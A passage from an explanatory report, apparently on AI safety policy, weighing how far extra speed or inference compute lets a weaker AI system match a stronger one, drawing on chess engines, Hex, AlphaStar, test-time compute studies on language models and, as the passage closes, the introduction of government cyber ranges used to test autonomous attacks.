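Thresholds may also change as developers learn more. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. According to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*, the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about how to measure thresholds, particularly in biology. Each company chooses its own wording and tests, so OpenAI's Critical level may not match a rival's highest level. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a starting point for shared safety standards, which could make companies' thresholds easier to compare.

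The main reply is that precautions need a trigger. A developer that promises to be careful when risks seem serious can always decide that the current model's risks aren't serious enough, especially when a competitor is about to release a model. A written threshold gives employees and outsiders something definite to hold the company to. Astra is a reasonable example of this working, since the possibility of crossing a threshold led to real restrictions within a day of the company's assessment.

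Developers can act before a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, and in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber assistance without reaching the critical level. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High capability level in cybersecurity. Acting earlier produces more false alarms, but it gives developers more time to build safeguards.

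Competition can still weaken a developer's commitment. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

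## Evidence from games: thinking time against playing strength

A regulator who wanted speed to count towards a capability threshold would need to know how much extra speed makes up for a given gap in ability. This is easiest to measure in games, because every match has a clear result, two programs can play thousands of matches, and a tester can double one program's thinking time without changing anything else about it.

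### Turning ratings into results

Chess players and chess programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how a match will go. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected share of the points, counting a draw as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 14 | 52% |
| 70 | 60% |
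| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The main weakness of these ratings, as Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, is the assumption that if A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A will tend to beat C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings would be uninformative.

Elo's formula is the same as Tullock's contest formula, with strength on a logarithmic scale. If we treat thinking time as strength, we can find the exponent by dividing the rating points gained per doubling of time by about 120. Games therefore give us a measured value for the exponent, which the contest models couldn't provide for any real contest.

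### What twice the thinking time buys

A chess program, or engine, chooses a move by examining positions that might follow, so more time lets it examine more of them. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (July 2021), hippke, a user of the online forum LessWrong, measured how much this helps. The engine Stockfish 8 played a copy of itself that had half as much time, that copy played another with half its time, and so on for twelve halvings.

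| Positions examined per move | Change in rating | Points lost | Average per halving | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 97 | 24 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 403 | 101 | 0.8 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 899 | 225 | 1.9 |

Each row covers a sixteenfold cut in thinking time, but the last cut lowered playing strength by nine times as many points as the first. At the longest thinking times, an engine with ten times the speed of an identical opponent would gain about 80 points and score 61%. At the shortest, it would gain nearly 750 points and score almost 99%. Speed therefore helps most when both sides are short of time.

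The drop at each step ranged from 14 points to 335, and hippke played only 100 games for each of the early steps. Over 100 games, a 14-point gap means a score of about 52 to 48, which could easily be luck, but the overall decline is far too large to be explained that way.

It is less clear how much of the decline comes from chess itself. Extra time must eventually stop helping, because perfect play can't be improved. But engine design evidently matters too, since Houdini 3, another engine, from 2013, gained 79 points when it went from about two million to four million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 gained 28 over nearly the same range. Hippke explained in the comments that developers do most of their testing in fast games and that nobody tunes an engine for very slow computers.

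### Old engines on new computers

Those figures compare an engine with itself. Comparing speed with quality requires giving a worse engine more time than a better one. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano proposed doing this with two matches between an old engine and a new one, and offered prizes of up to $10,000. The first match would run the old engine on a computer of its own period and measure how little computation the new engine needed to beat it. The second would run the new engine on a modern computer and measure how much computation the old engine needed to win.

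Comparing engines on an old computer could give a very different answer from comparing them on a new one, because developers adapt engines to the computers they have. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine could win with 1% of the old computer's power, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new computer's power to win.

Hippke had already tried something close to the first match. *Measuring hardware overhang* (August 2020) estimates that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, on a 100 MHz home computer from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue used 480 special chess chips to beat him in 1997. A year after the estimate, hippke looked up how fast old processors ran Stockfish and moved the date from 1994 to 1997. The engines available at the time didn't play that well on home computers until about 2006. Hippke estimated that the better software was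 equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, or a hundred to a thousand times the computation.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (July 2021) covers the second match. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor in 2021 ran Stockfish only about eight times as fast as one in 2013, so the old engine on the new computer would still have lost. The eightfold speedup raised the old engine's rating by 189 points. That was half of the gap between the two versions on a list that rates many different engines, and 30% of the gap that Stockfish's developers found by playing versions against each other.

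These numbers don't fit together very well. An eightfold speedup is three doublings, and a 32-fold speedup is five. The first doublings should help most, yet the first three closed no more than half the gap. Hippke also tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and the factor might be different in slower ones. But the result is probably right to within a few doublings, and it hasn't gone out of date, since it compares two fixed programs.

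Part of Stockfish 13's advantage over Stockfish 3 came from a new way of evaluating positions. Stockfish has used a small neural network for this since version 12, while Stockfish 3 used hand-written rules. Enough extra search could still make up for Stockfish 3's less accurate evaluation.

Hippke had less success with Rebel 6, an engine from a series that won a world computer championship in 1992. On a modern computer it lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish. The gap in strength was clearly huge, but we can't tell from this result how much more speed Rebel would have needed to close it.

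If every eight years of software progress gave a factor of 32, fifteen years would give about 660 and 24 years about 33,000. One participant in *The future of computer chess*, a forum discussion active in November 2025, claimed that a recent Stockfish easily beats Fruit 2.1, an engine from 2005, with a thousandth of its thinking time. The claim is unverified and unclear about which version of Stockfish played, but it is roughly what hippke's result would predict.

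The gap may be larger still in Go. A commenter on Christiano's proposal said that KataGo, a modern Go program, reaches strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search, and that older programs can't reach that level even on large computing clusters. Most of KataGo's strength comes from its neural network, and training that network took a great deal of computation that was never used for the older programs.

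With unlimited time, an old engine could catch up in either game, because searching every continuation would find the best move. No real computer could finish that search. In chess, a fast old engine can match one that is several years newer, but each further step in quality multiplies the speed it needs.

### More training or more search

Engines from different years differ in many aspects of their design, which complicates comparisons between them. Jones avoided this by using one method and varying the amount of computation. He chose Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He trained about 200 neural networks using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. During play, the network guides a search through possible moves.

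Jones saved 2,800 versions of these networks at different stages of training and ran about 700 million games between them. Above a minimum amount of training, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until play was perfect. By the standard formula, a player with twice its opponent's compute should therefore win about 70% of games, though Jones put the figure at roughly two thirds.

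Jones noticed that a very simple game gives the same result as Hex. Each player draws one random number for every unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the opponent's compute wins exactly two thirds of the time, which corresponds to an exponent of one. He suggested that skill at Hex might mean having a larger pool of strategies to choose from, though he said the match could be a coincidence.

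Jones also varied how much the programs searched during a game, using a board nine cells wide. A program with a tenth of its rival's training compute could keep up by searching about fifteen times as much per move, and one with a hundredth would need about 225 times as much. He tested searches of 1 to 512 positions. If the relationship held across that range, the largest search could make up for about a 200-fold deficit in training compute. But the benefit of extra search levelled off for each network, so more speed would not have helped indefinitely.

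This result surprised Jones, who had expected search during a game to take much less compute than training. He came to think that search is efficient because it only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the model for every position.

Jones wondered whether strength would suddenly spike as a network acquired some key insight. It never did, although he thought this might be due to Hex's simple rules. Networks with too little training played no better than random, and the minimum training needed to beat random play rose fourfold with each increase in board size. Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). Researchers have since looked for the trade-off between training and thinking time in language models.

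### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

More computation can be used to search more, or to have many separate players propose moves and then choose among them. In 1999, Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each of their moves. He won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

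In 1996, Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd of internet voters. The 1999 team was much better organised. It had about a day for each move, a discussion forum, and four young experts who recommended moves. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected everybody's suggestions and the replies to them in one shared analysis. From the tenth move to the fiftieth, the team followed her recommendation every time. Her tenth move, which nobody had played before in a recorded game, gave the team a good position.

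The team could still have drawn the game on its 54th move. Étienne Bacrot, another of the experts, recommended a move that would have held the draw, but the majority followed Krush and chose one that lost. The team had found the right move, but voters had no reliable way to check it because chess programs of the time couldn't judge the position reliably. People confirmed the mistake only after building a special database for that ending.

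Kasparov versus the World was only one game, and it wasn't a clean test of whether many weaker players can match one stronger player. Strong grandmasters helped the team, some voters used chess programs, and Kasparov had his own advisers. The game still suggests that a large group can come close to matching a much better player if somebody organises its work, and that more voters wouldn't have fixed the group's worst mistake.

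### Games without turns

In chess, a player who thinks faster still gets only one move per turn, but StarCraft II has no turns. Each player runs an economy, builds a base and commands an army at the same time, so acting faster means doing more. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat each of two professional players five games to none. Many viewers complained that it had won through inhuman speed.

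DeepMind limited AlphaStar's rate of action, and the averages looked fair. In one game it averaged 180 actions a minute, compared with 270 for its opponent, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. But *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) found that MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, when each action mattered.

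Korzekwa found no professional who clearly exceeded about 450 useful actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more with perfect accuracy, for five seconds at a time, in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but thought this was harder to prove than many critics believed. AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, while MaNa had to move a camera around it. A version that had to use a camera lost to MaNa in January 2019, but it had also had only half as much training.

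Korzekwa mentions simple earlier programs that could control dozens of units individually in battle, which no person can do, but still couldn't beat a highly skilled player. AlphaStar probably needed both its speed and a fairly good grasp of strategy.

For its next test, DeepMind set stricter limits and had a professional player approve them. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, including camera movements. It still ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. This is strong evidence that it had skill apart from its speed, but most of those opponents were much weaker than MaNa.

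DeepMind also tried other limits on how fast the program could act. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a lower cap made the program considerably weaker. A higher cap also made it weaker, which the team hadn't expected. They suggested that a faster program may have spent its training perfecting small battlefield manoeuvres instead of learning a variety of strategies. A speed advantage can evidently leave a system less capable if the system learns to depend on it.

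### Slowing down a language model

In late 2024, a LessWrong user tested the effect of slowing down a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, as it played StarCraft II through written descriptions of the game. The model could beat a level-five computer opponent about half the time when the game paused for each answer, but never when the game kept running. The experimenter therefore switched to the weakest opponent, which follows simple rules, and added a delay to each of the model's answers.

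| Average time per answer | Games won out of ten |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 10 |
| 12 seconds | 10 |
| 18 seconds | 9 |
| 25 seconds | 7 |
| 31 seconds | 2 |
| 37 seconds | 0 |

The model was the same throughout, so delay alone turned consistent wins into consistent losses. Delay made little difference until answers took more than three times as long as normal, then quickly became decisive. With ten games at each setting, the exact point at which the win rate drops is uncertain.

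One of the model's summaries casts doubt on the experimenter's view that the model kept making good decisions but acted on them too late. Almost 14 minutes into a game, with over 12,000 minerals unspent and an army made up entirely of workers, the model described the situation as "early game" and cited its large stock of minerals as a sign of a strong economy. A better player with the same delay might have done much better.

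The writer Gwern raised a related objection, that a system trained to play at one speed will play badly at another because the best strategy changes. A fast player should control every unit in detail, while a slow one should invest in its economy and build defences that fire without orders. The slowed model "just doesn't know how" to play slowly, so the test overstates the disadvantage of being slow. Gwern warned that relying on such a test could lead people to conclude that slow AI systems are safer than they are. He proposed training players from scratch at many speeds, in a game simple enough to make that affordable.

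The experimenter replied that a model with better reasoning might notice that it was too slow and change its strategy without any training. The experiment can't settle this, because GPT-3.5 was already an old model at the time. DeepMind's results partly answer Gwern, because its programs trained under their action limits, and the slower ones were still weaker. His objection also applies to the chess tests, since an engine tuned for the computers of 2013 may waste some of the extra time it gets on a faster computer.

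### What games leave out

The rules of a game don't change, and they are programmed in exactly. When Stockfish looks ten moves ahead, every position it examines could really occur. A system planning a military campaign has to predict how the enemy, the weather and its own side's equipment will behave, and errors in those predictions build up the further ahead it looks. Extra thinking time probably helps less there, unless the system can use some of it to get better information.

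Games also take unusually little time and computing power to repeat. Jones could run about a thousand games of Hex a second on one graphics chip, and the versions of AlphaStar that beat MaNa had each played for the equivalent of hundreds of years. A weak program can become a strong one through this repetition because each game produces a correct result without extra work. Few other kinds of work provide such reliable and easily obtained feedback, though finding flaws in software comes fairly close.

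The two sides in a game also have the same moves available. Stockfish 13 chooses better moves than Stockfish 3, but the older engine could play every one of them, and with more time it often finds them. So we can't learn from chess how much speed helps against an opponent who can do something the faster side has never thought of.

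## Experiments that give a weaker language model more computation

Unlike two versions of Stockfish, two language models may differ in which tasks they can do at all. A faster model can write more tokens before a deadline, so researchers can estimate how much speed helps by giving a weaker model more tokens and seeing whether it catches up with a better one.

### Ways to spend more tokens

A model can use extra tokens to reason for longer in one attempt, or to make many attempts at the same problem. If it makes many attempts and there is no reliable verifier, the operator can take the most common answer, or have a second model score the answers and take the highest-scoring one.

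Search with a verifier combines reasoning with repeated attempts. A scoring model rates each step of a partial solution, and the main model continues only from the steps that score well. On a geometry problem, the main model might write 16 possible first steps, keep the best four, and write four second steps for each. A chess engine searches in a similar way, but it can list the legal moves from the rules, while a language model has to generate its own candidate steps.

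### Small models that matched large ones

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt each mathematics or programming problem up to 10,000 times. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from software projects, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which used two stronger models, solved 43% with one attempt.

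With only five attempts per problem, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems and cost $10.80 for the whole test. With one attempt per problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and cost $51, and GPT-4o solved 24% and cost $39. In this case, running five times as fast or with five times as many copies would be enough for the weaker model to overtake a better model that had time for only one attempt.

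Repetition still helped less than the average success rate would suggest. If the DeepSeek model had had a 15.9% chance on every problem, five attempts would have solved 58% of them, and 250 would have solved practically all. It evidently had good odds on some problems and almost none on others. The table applies the same calculation to several models, of which Gemma-2B fell furthest short:

| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Expected if all problems were equally hard |
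|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software problems | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | almost 100% |
| Pythia-160M, high-school competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) | almost 100% |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) | 86% |
| All eight Pythia models, competitive programming | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) | 0% |

Some of Pythia-160M's 57% probably came from lucky guesses, because Brown and colleagues judged attempts only by their final answers, and many answers to such problems are small whole numbers. A working program is much harder to guess. The Pythia models' complete failure at programming is the closest result in these experiments to Vinge's sped-up dog. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models failed because they had seen too little code in training.

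The team also gave two Llama-3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, equal amounts of inference compute, which let the smaller model make roughly nine attempts for each one by the larger. The smaller model found at least one correct solution to more of the problems on two mathematics tests and a test of formal proofs, but the larger model almost always did better at competitive programming.

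Problem difficulty also mattered in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 high-school competition problems. The researchers trained one version of the model to revise its own answers and another to judge individual steps. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. Easy problems benefited most from revising a single answer, while hard ones did better with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the right method for each level could match the usual approach, picking the best of many separate answers, with about a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used for the 2,048 attempts.

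The researchers then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. When both used the same total computation, the small model often did better on easy and medium questions. On the hardest questions, extra inference barely helped the small model, and the larger model did better.

"The same total computation" is more generous to the small model than it sounds, because Snell and colleagues included training. A larger model costs more to train as well as to run, so the small model could spend the saving on inference. For a model *M* times larger, the small model's inference allowance grows by a factor of:

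*M* + 3(*M* − 1) ÷ *R*

Here *R* is the number of tokens the large model will write in use, divided by the number of tokens in its training data. With *M* at 14, the small model gets about 258 times the inference if *R* is 0.16, 63 times if *R* is 0.79, and 16 times if *R* is 22. A contest between finished models involves no further training, so the fair factor is 14. The closest case in the experiment is an *R* of 22, where the small model kept its advantage only on easier questions.

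*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports closing an even larger gap. With the right method, a model with one billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1. A second model scored the small models' steps, so the whole system needed more than their size alone indicates. The best method also varied with the scoring model and the difficulty of the problem. These results support the case for speed on mathematics problems with one definite answer, but they may not carry over to work where nobody can score the steps.

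### When the check is unreliable

A system can generate the right answer but fail to select it. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, the smaller Llama-3 model produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of mathematics problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. But when the system had to choose one answer, by voting or with a scoring model, its best success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

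Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 5% of attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one, adding more attempts makes the vote more likely to select the wrong answer.

A verifier that sometimes passes wrong answers imposes a different limit. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this with two sets of short programming tasks. Each task came with a few tests, and models kept trying until a program passed them. The researchers then ran a longer set of hidden tests to check whether the program was correct.

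Weaker models' programs passed the first tests but failed the hidden ones more often than stronger models' programs did. This limits the accuracy a weak model can reach through repeated attempts. If 80% of the programs that a weak model gets past the first tests are correct, and a strong model writes a correct program 85% of the time on its first try, the weak model cannot match that accuracy even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would have raised the limit.

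The best number of attempts can also be surprisingly small if wrong answers do harm. Imagine 50 easy tasks, on which each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and the tests catch every mistake. On another 50 hard tasks, each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct and a 3% chance of being wrong but passing anyway. If an undetected mistake costs as much as a correct program is worth, the results are:

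| Maximum attempts per task | Correct programs | Undetected mistakes | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 1.5 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 50.7 | 6.9 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 62.3 | 36.9 | 25.4 |

The first few attempts mostly finish the easy tasks. Later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is usually still wrong. Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models. Even when they set no penalty for computation, the best limit was often five attempts or fewer. When they penalized mistakes heavily enough, the best limit for the weakest models was zero.

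People wrote these tests, and the results might differ for tests that a language model writes for itself. A verifier that wrongly rejects good answers is much less of a problem, since the system can usually try again. A proof checker is better still, because it never accepts an invalid proof, though people still have to make sure it is checking the statement they care about.

Sometimes the check works well but the model produces too few good ideas. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) used DeepSeek V3.2, with its reasoning mode switched off, to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model solved 15.5% of 400 public puzzles when it answered directly.

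Moghe and Chin then ran five copies of the model to look for patterns, and had another copy turn their findings into a program, which the system could check by running it on the example grids. The system solved 57.5% of the puzzles, with two submissions allowed for each, at $0.25 per puzzle. When they let it look for new patterns after a program failed, the score rose to 67.25%, at $0.62 per puzzle.

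In the simpler version, choosing programs by checking them against the example grids achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice among the candidates would have. Better checking could therefore add little, and the improvement came from producing different ideas. The experiments used the same model throughout, so its possible exposure to some of the public puzzles in training can't easily explain the fourfold gain.

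### Larger budgets for leading models

Most of those experiments used models that are now old. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues tested six newer ones, released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They ran all six on five tests and added earlier results from two sets of cyber tasks, which brought the total to 12 models.

The five main tests were FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects), TerminalBench (jobs done by typing commands into a computer), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) and the hard questions from HealthBench (medical conversations). Each model made ten runs at every task, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. When a run became too long for the model to read at once, a summary replaced the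 earlier parts. If a model kept submitting essentially the same answer, the run ended.

The team compared scores at the token budgets that testers usually allow with scores at much larger ones. The last column here divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled:

| Test | Tasks | Usual budget (upper end) | Extended budget | Average gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
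| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small because the budget grew by little more than a third. Per doubling of the budget, it was nearly as large as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving when they reached the budget limit. Extra computation failed most clearly on HealthBench, where a budget some 600 times larger added almost nothing. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge that the questions required, but McFadyen and colleagues also mention problems with the automatic marking and with how they ran the models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the gains varied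 so much between models that the average is a poor estimate of any one model's gain.

Feedback from a verifier nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5. It made no clear difference on FrontierMath or TerminalBench, where models can run code to check some of their own work.

The scoring was also generous. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When the team counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests. A user without a verifier would also have trouble knowing which answer to keep.

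McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed number of tokens across ten shorter attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. At the largest budgets, this raised the average score from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It added only about three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and six on TerminalBench.

At smaller budgets, one long attempt did better on those last three tests. Ten attempts at FrontierMath beat a single attempt only when they had at least nine million tokens combined, or about 900,000 each. On SWE-Bench Pro, they needed about 2.3 million each. This is good evidence that serial speed and throughput are not interchangeable. Ten slow copies can't replace one fast copy on such tasks if a deadline stops each slow copy well short of a serious attempt.

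Newer models benefited less from splitting their tokens among copies, and three of them scored worse on FrontierMath when they did so. On the same test, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller token budgets, while later models generally kept improving. These patterns are tentative because only six models were tested, but they suggest that weaker models gain more from extra copies and stronger models from extra time.

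### Did newer models reach further or just work faster?

A newer model might score higher because it solves tasks older models can't, because it succeeds more often on tasks both can solve, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these three factors reach, reliability and efficiency and estimate them separately. They define efficiency as the number of output tokens a model needs to solve a task within its reach. The table gives their estimated changes from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. The token figures are percentages converted from their logarithmic results.

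| Test | Reach | Tokens needed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +60 points |
| Cyber exercises | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | −19% | +10 points |

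Reach rose on all six tests, reliability on five and token efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cyber exercises, reach rose more on harder tasks.

How a rival with an older model can keep up depends on how the newer model is better. If the newer model only needs a quarter of the tokens, the rival can run its own model four times as fast. If the newer model is more reliable, the rival can make more attempts, provided it has a verifier. But if the newer model solves tasks that the older one couldn't solve dependably even with millions of tokens, an ordinary speed advantage won't be enough. The newer model's ability to solve such tasks is therefore evidence that capability matters more than speed, at least on the harder tasks in these tests.

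This evidence is inconclusive, partly because the analysis gave every model the same large budget. It didn't test how an older model with many tokens compares with a newer one with few, which is the comparison most relevant to a fast but less capable side. Reach also requires two successes in five runs, so an older model that solves a task once in 50 tries would usually get no credit. With 100 tries and a good verifier, that model would have an 87% chance of solving the task at least once. Some models were also still improving when they ran out of tokens, so a larger budget might have extended their reach.

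The FrontierMath figures are especially uncertain. There are only 12 tasks, so each one changes reach by more than eight percentage points, and newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training. The token counts also don't measure time.

### How much inference replaces training?

Researchers have tried to use such results to estimate how much inference compute can substitute for a given amount of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla made one such estimate in August 2026 from public test results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million.

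He describes this as exchanging 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one order of magnitude of training compute. An exchange of 1.4 orders would be a factor of about 25, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, which is 1.2 orders.

Even 14 probably overstates the extra computation, because each token takes more computation on a larger model. How much more depends on how developers split the extra training compute between model size and training data, since only size increases the computation per token.

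| How developers used ten times the training compute | Increase in model size | Extra inference compute the weaker model needs |
|---|---|---|
| More data only | none | 14 times |
| More data and a larger model, equally | 3.2 times | 4.5 times |
| A larger model only | 10 times | 1.4 times |

Comparing the models by time gives a different result again. In the middle case, the smaller model would write about 1.8 times as fast as the larger one on the same chips, based on Erdil's rule that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of model size. It would need a further eightfold speedup to write its 1.6 million tokens in the time the larger model takes to write 111,300.

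Ruiloba Portilla considers his result consistent with *Trading off compute in training and inference*, which Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson published with Epoch AI in 2023. By his account, they found that one to two extra orders of magnitude of inference compute could save about one order of magnitude of training compute. His result of 1.2 orders is within that range if we count tokens, but if we count computation, the result is within it only when the models are nearly the same size. In the middle case, the figure is about 0.7 orders, which would make inference a better substitute for training than Villalobos and Atkinson estimated.

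These figures are all imprecise. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so Ruiloba Portilla relied on estimates. He also compared groups of models that differ in age and design. The factor of 14 is close to the one in Jones's Hex experiments, where 15 times as much search made up for cutting training to a tenth, but the similarity may well be a coincidence.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b make a cleaner comparison because they were released on the same day. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute. It has 117 billion parameters and the smaller one has 21 billion, but the larger model uses only 5.1 billion for each token, compared with the smaller model's 3.6 billion. Each token therefore takes only about 1.4 times as much compute on the larger model, so comparing the two by number of tokens is reasonably fair.

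The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools while it talks to a customer, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models make better use of extra tokens on harder tests, while small models can catch up on easier ones, which fits Snell and colleagues' results. However, Ruiloba Portilla apparently calculated each model's gain from just two settings, low and high effort, so the fivefold figure could easily change with more data.

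A developer who expects a model to make many attempts can also plan for this when training it. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how best to divide a training budget between model size and data when the finished model would make repeated attempts. A one-billion-parameter model can make 70 attempts with the computation that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. The standard advice is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, but for repeated attempts Roberts and colleagues recommend a much smaller model trained on far more data.

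They checked this by training such models, which did better than models trained on the standard ratio. However, the models all had fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and the scoring assumed a perfect verifier. The result suggests that a side that prioritises speed could do better than expected from experiments with off-the-shelf models, but only on tasks where it can recognise success.

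### Which tasks let a weaker model catch up

The weaker model needs a reasonable chance of success on each attempt, not just a chance above zero. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write any answer. Even the Pythia models' 10,000 failures on a programming problem don't rule out a one in 5,000 chance of success, because a model with that chance would fail all 10,000 attempts about 14% of the time. A side with ten times its rival's speed can't use odds that low and needs a chance of around one in ten or twenty.

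It also needs a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers, and the verifier must be stricter when correct attempts are rarer. If one attempt in ten is correct and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 92% of the answers it accepts are right. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, the same verifier accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one. Formal proof checkers easily meet this standard, but most software tests don't.

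Failures also have to be harmless. In nearly all these experiments, a failed attempt used only tokens, and the model could start again from the same position. A company that releases faulty software to its customers can't start again like this, and neither can a negotiator who makes a bad offer.

When a task has all these features, a small advantage in speed can make up for a real difference in ability, as it did when the DeepSeek model made five attempts. But in most of the 2024 comparisons, the stronger model had only one attempt. If the stronger model also has time to make repeated attempts, the weaker model needs many more to stay ahead.

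A side that has both weaker and stronger models can combine them. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) describes systems that try a cheap model first and use a more capable one if the answer isn't good enough. On a sample of 100 grade-school mathematics problems, a small model solved 78%, while the rest required models that cost up to a hundred times as much per question. Across three case studies, systems that combined models and other software came within 2.5 to 4 points of a single large model's accuracy, while cutting delays by up to 60% and costs by up to 71%. This approach works well if the system can detect when the small model has failed. Otherwise it either keeps wrong answers or sends the large model problems the small one had already solved.

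## Evidence from cyber tests and attacks

Cyber tests are a good way to see whether speed can replace capability, because a break-in to a computer network either works or fails. Developers and governments now run many tests in which language models attack practice networks without human help.

Capture-the-flag exercises usually test one skill on one target. A cyber range is a simulated network of many computers that an attacker has to get through stage by stage. The model must keep track of what it has learned over hours of work and recover from its mistakes. If it can do 31 of 32 steps but never the last one, it can't take over the network.

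### Two simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network with about 20 computers. A full takeover requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. In both, the model starts with access to the network.

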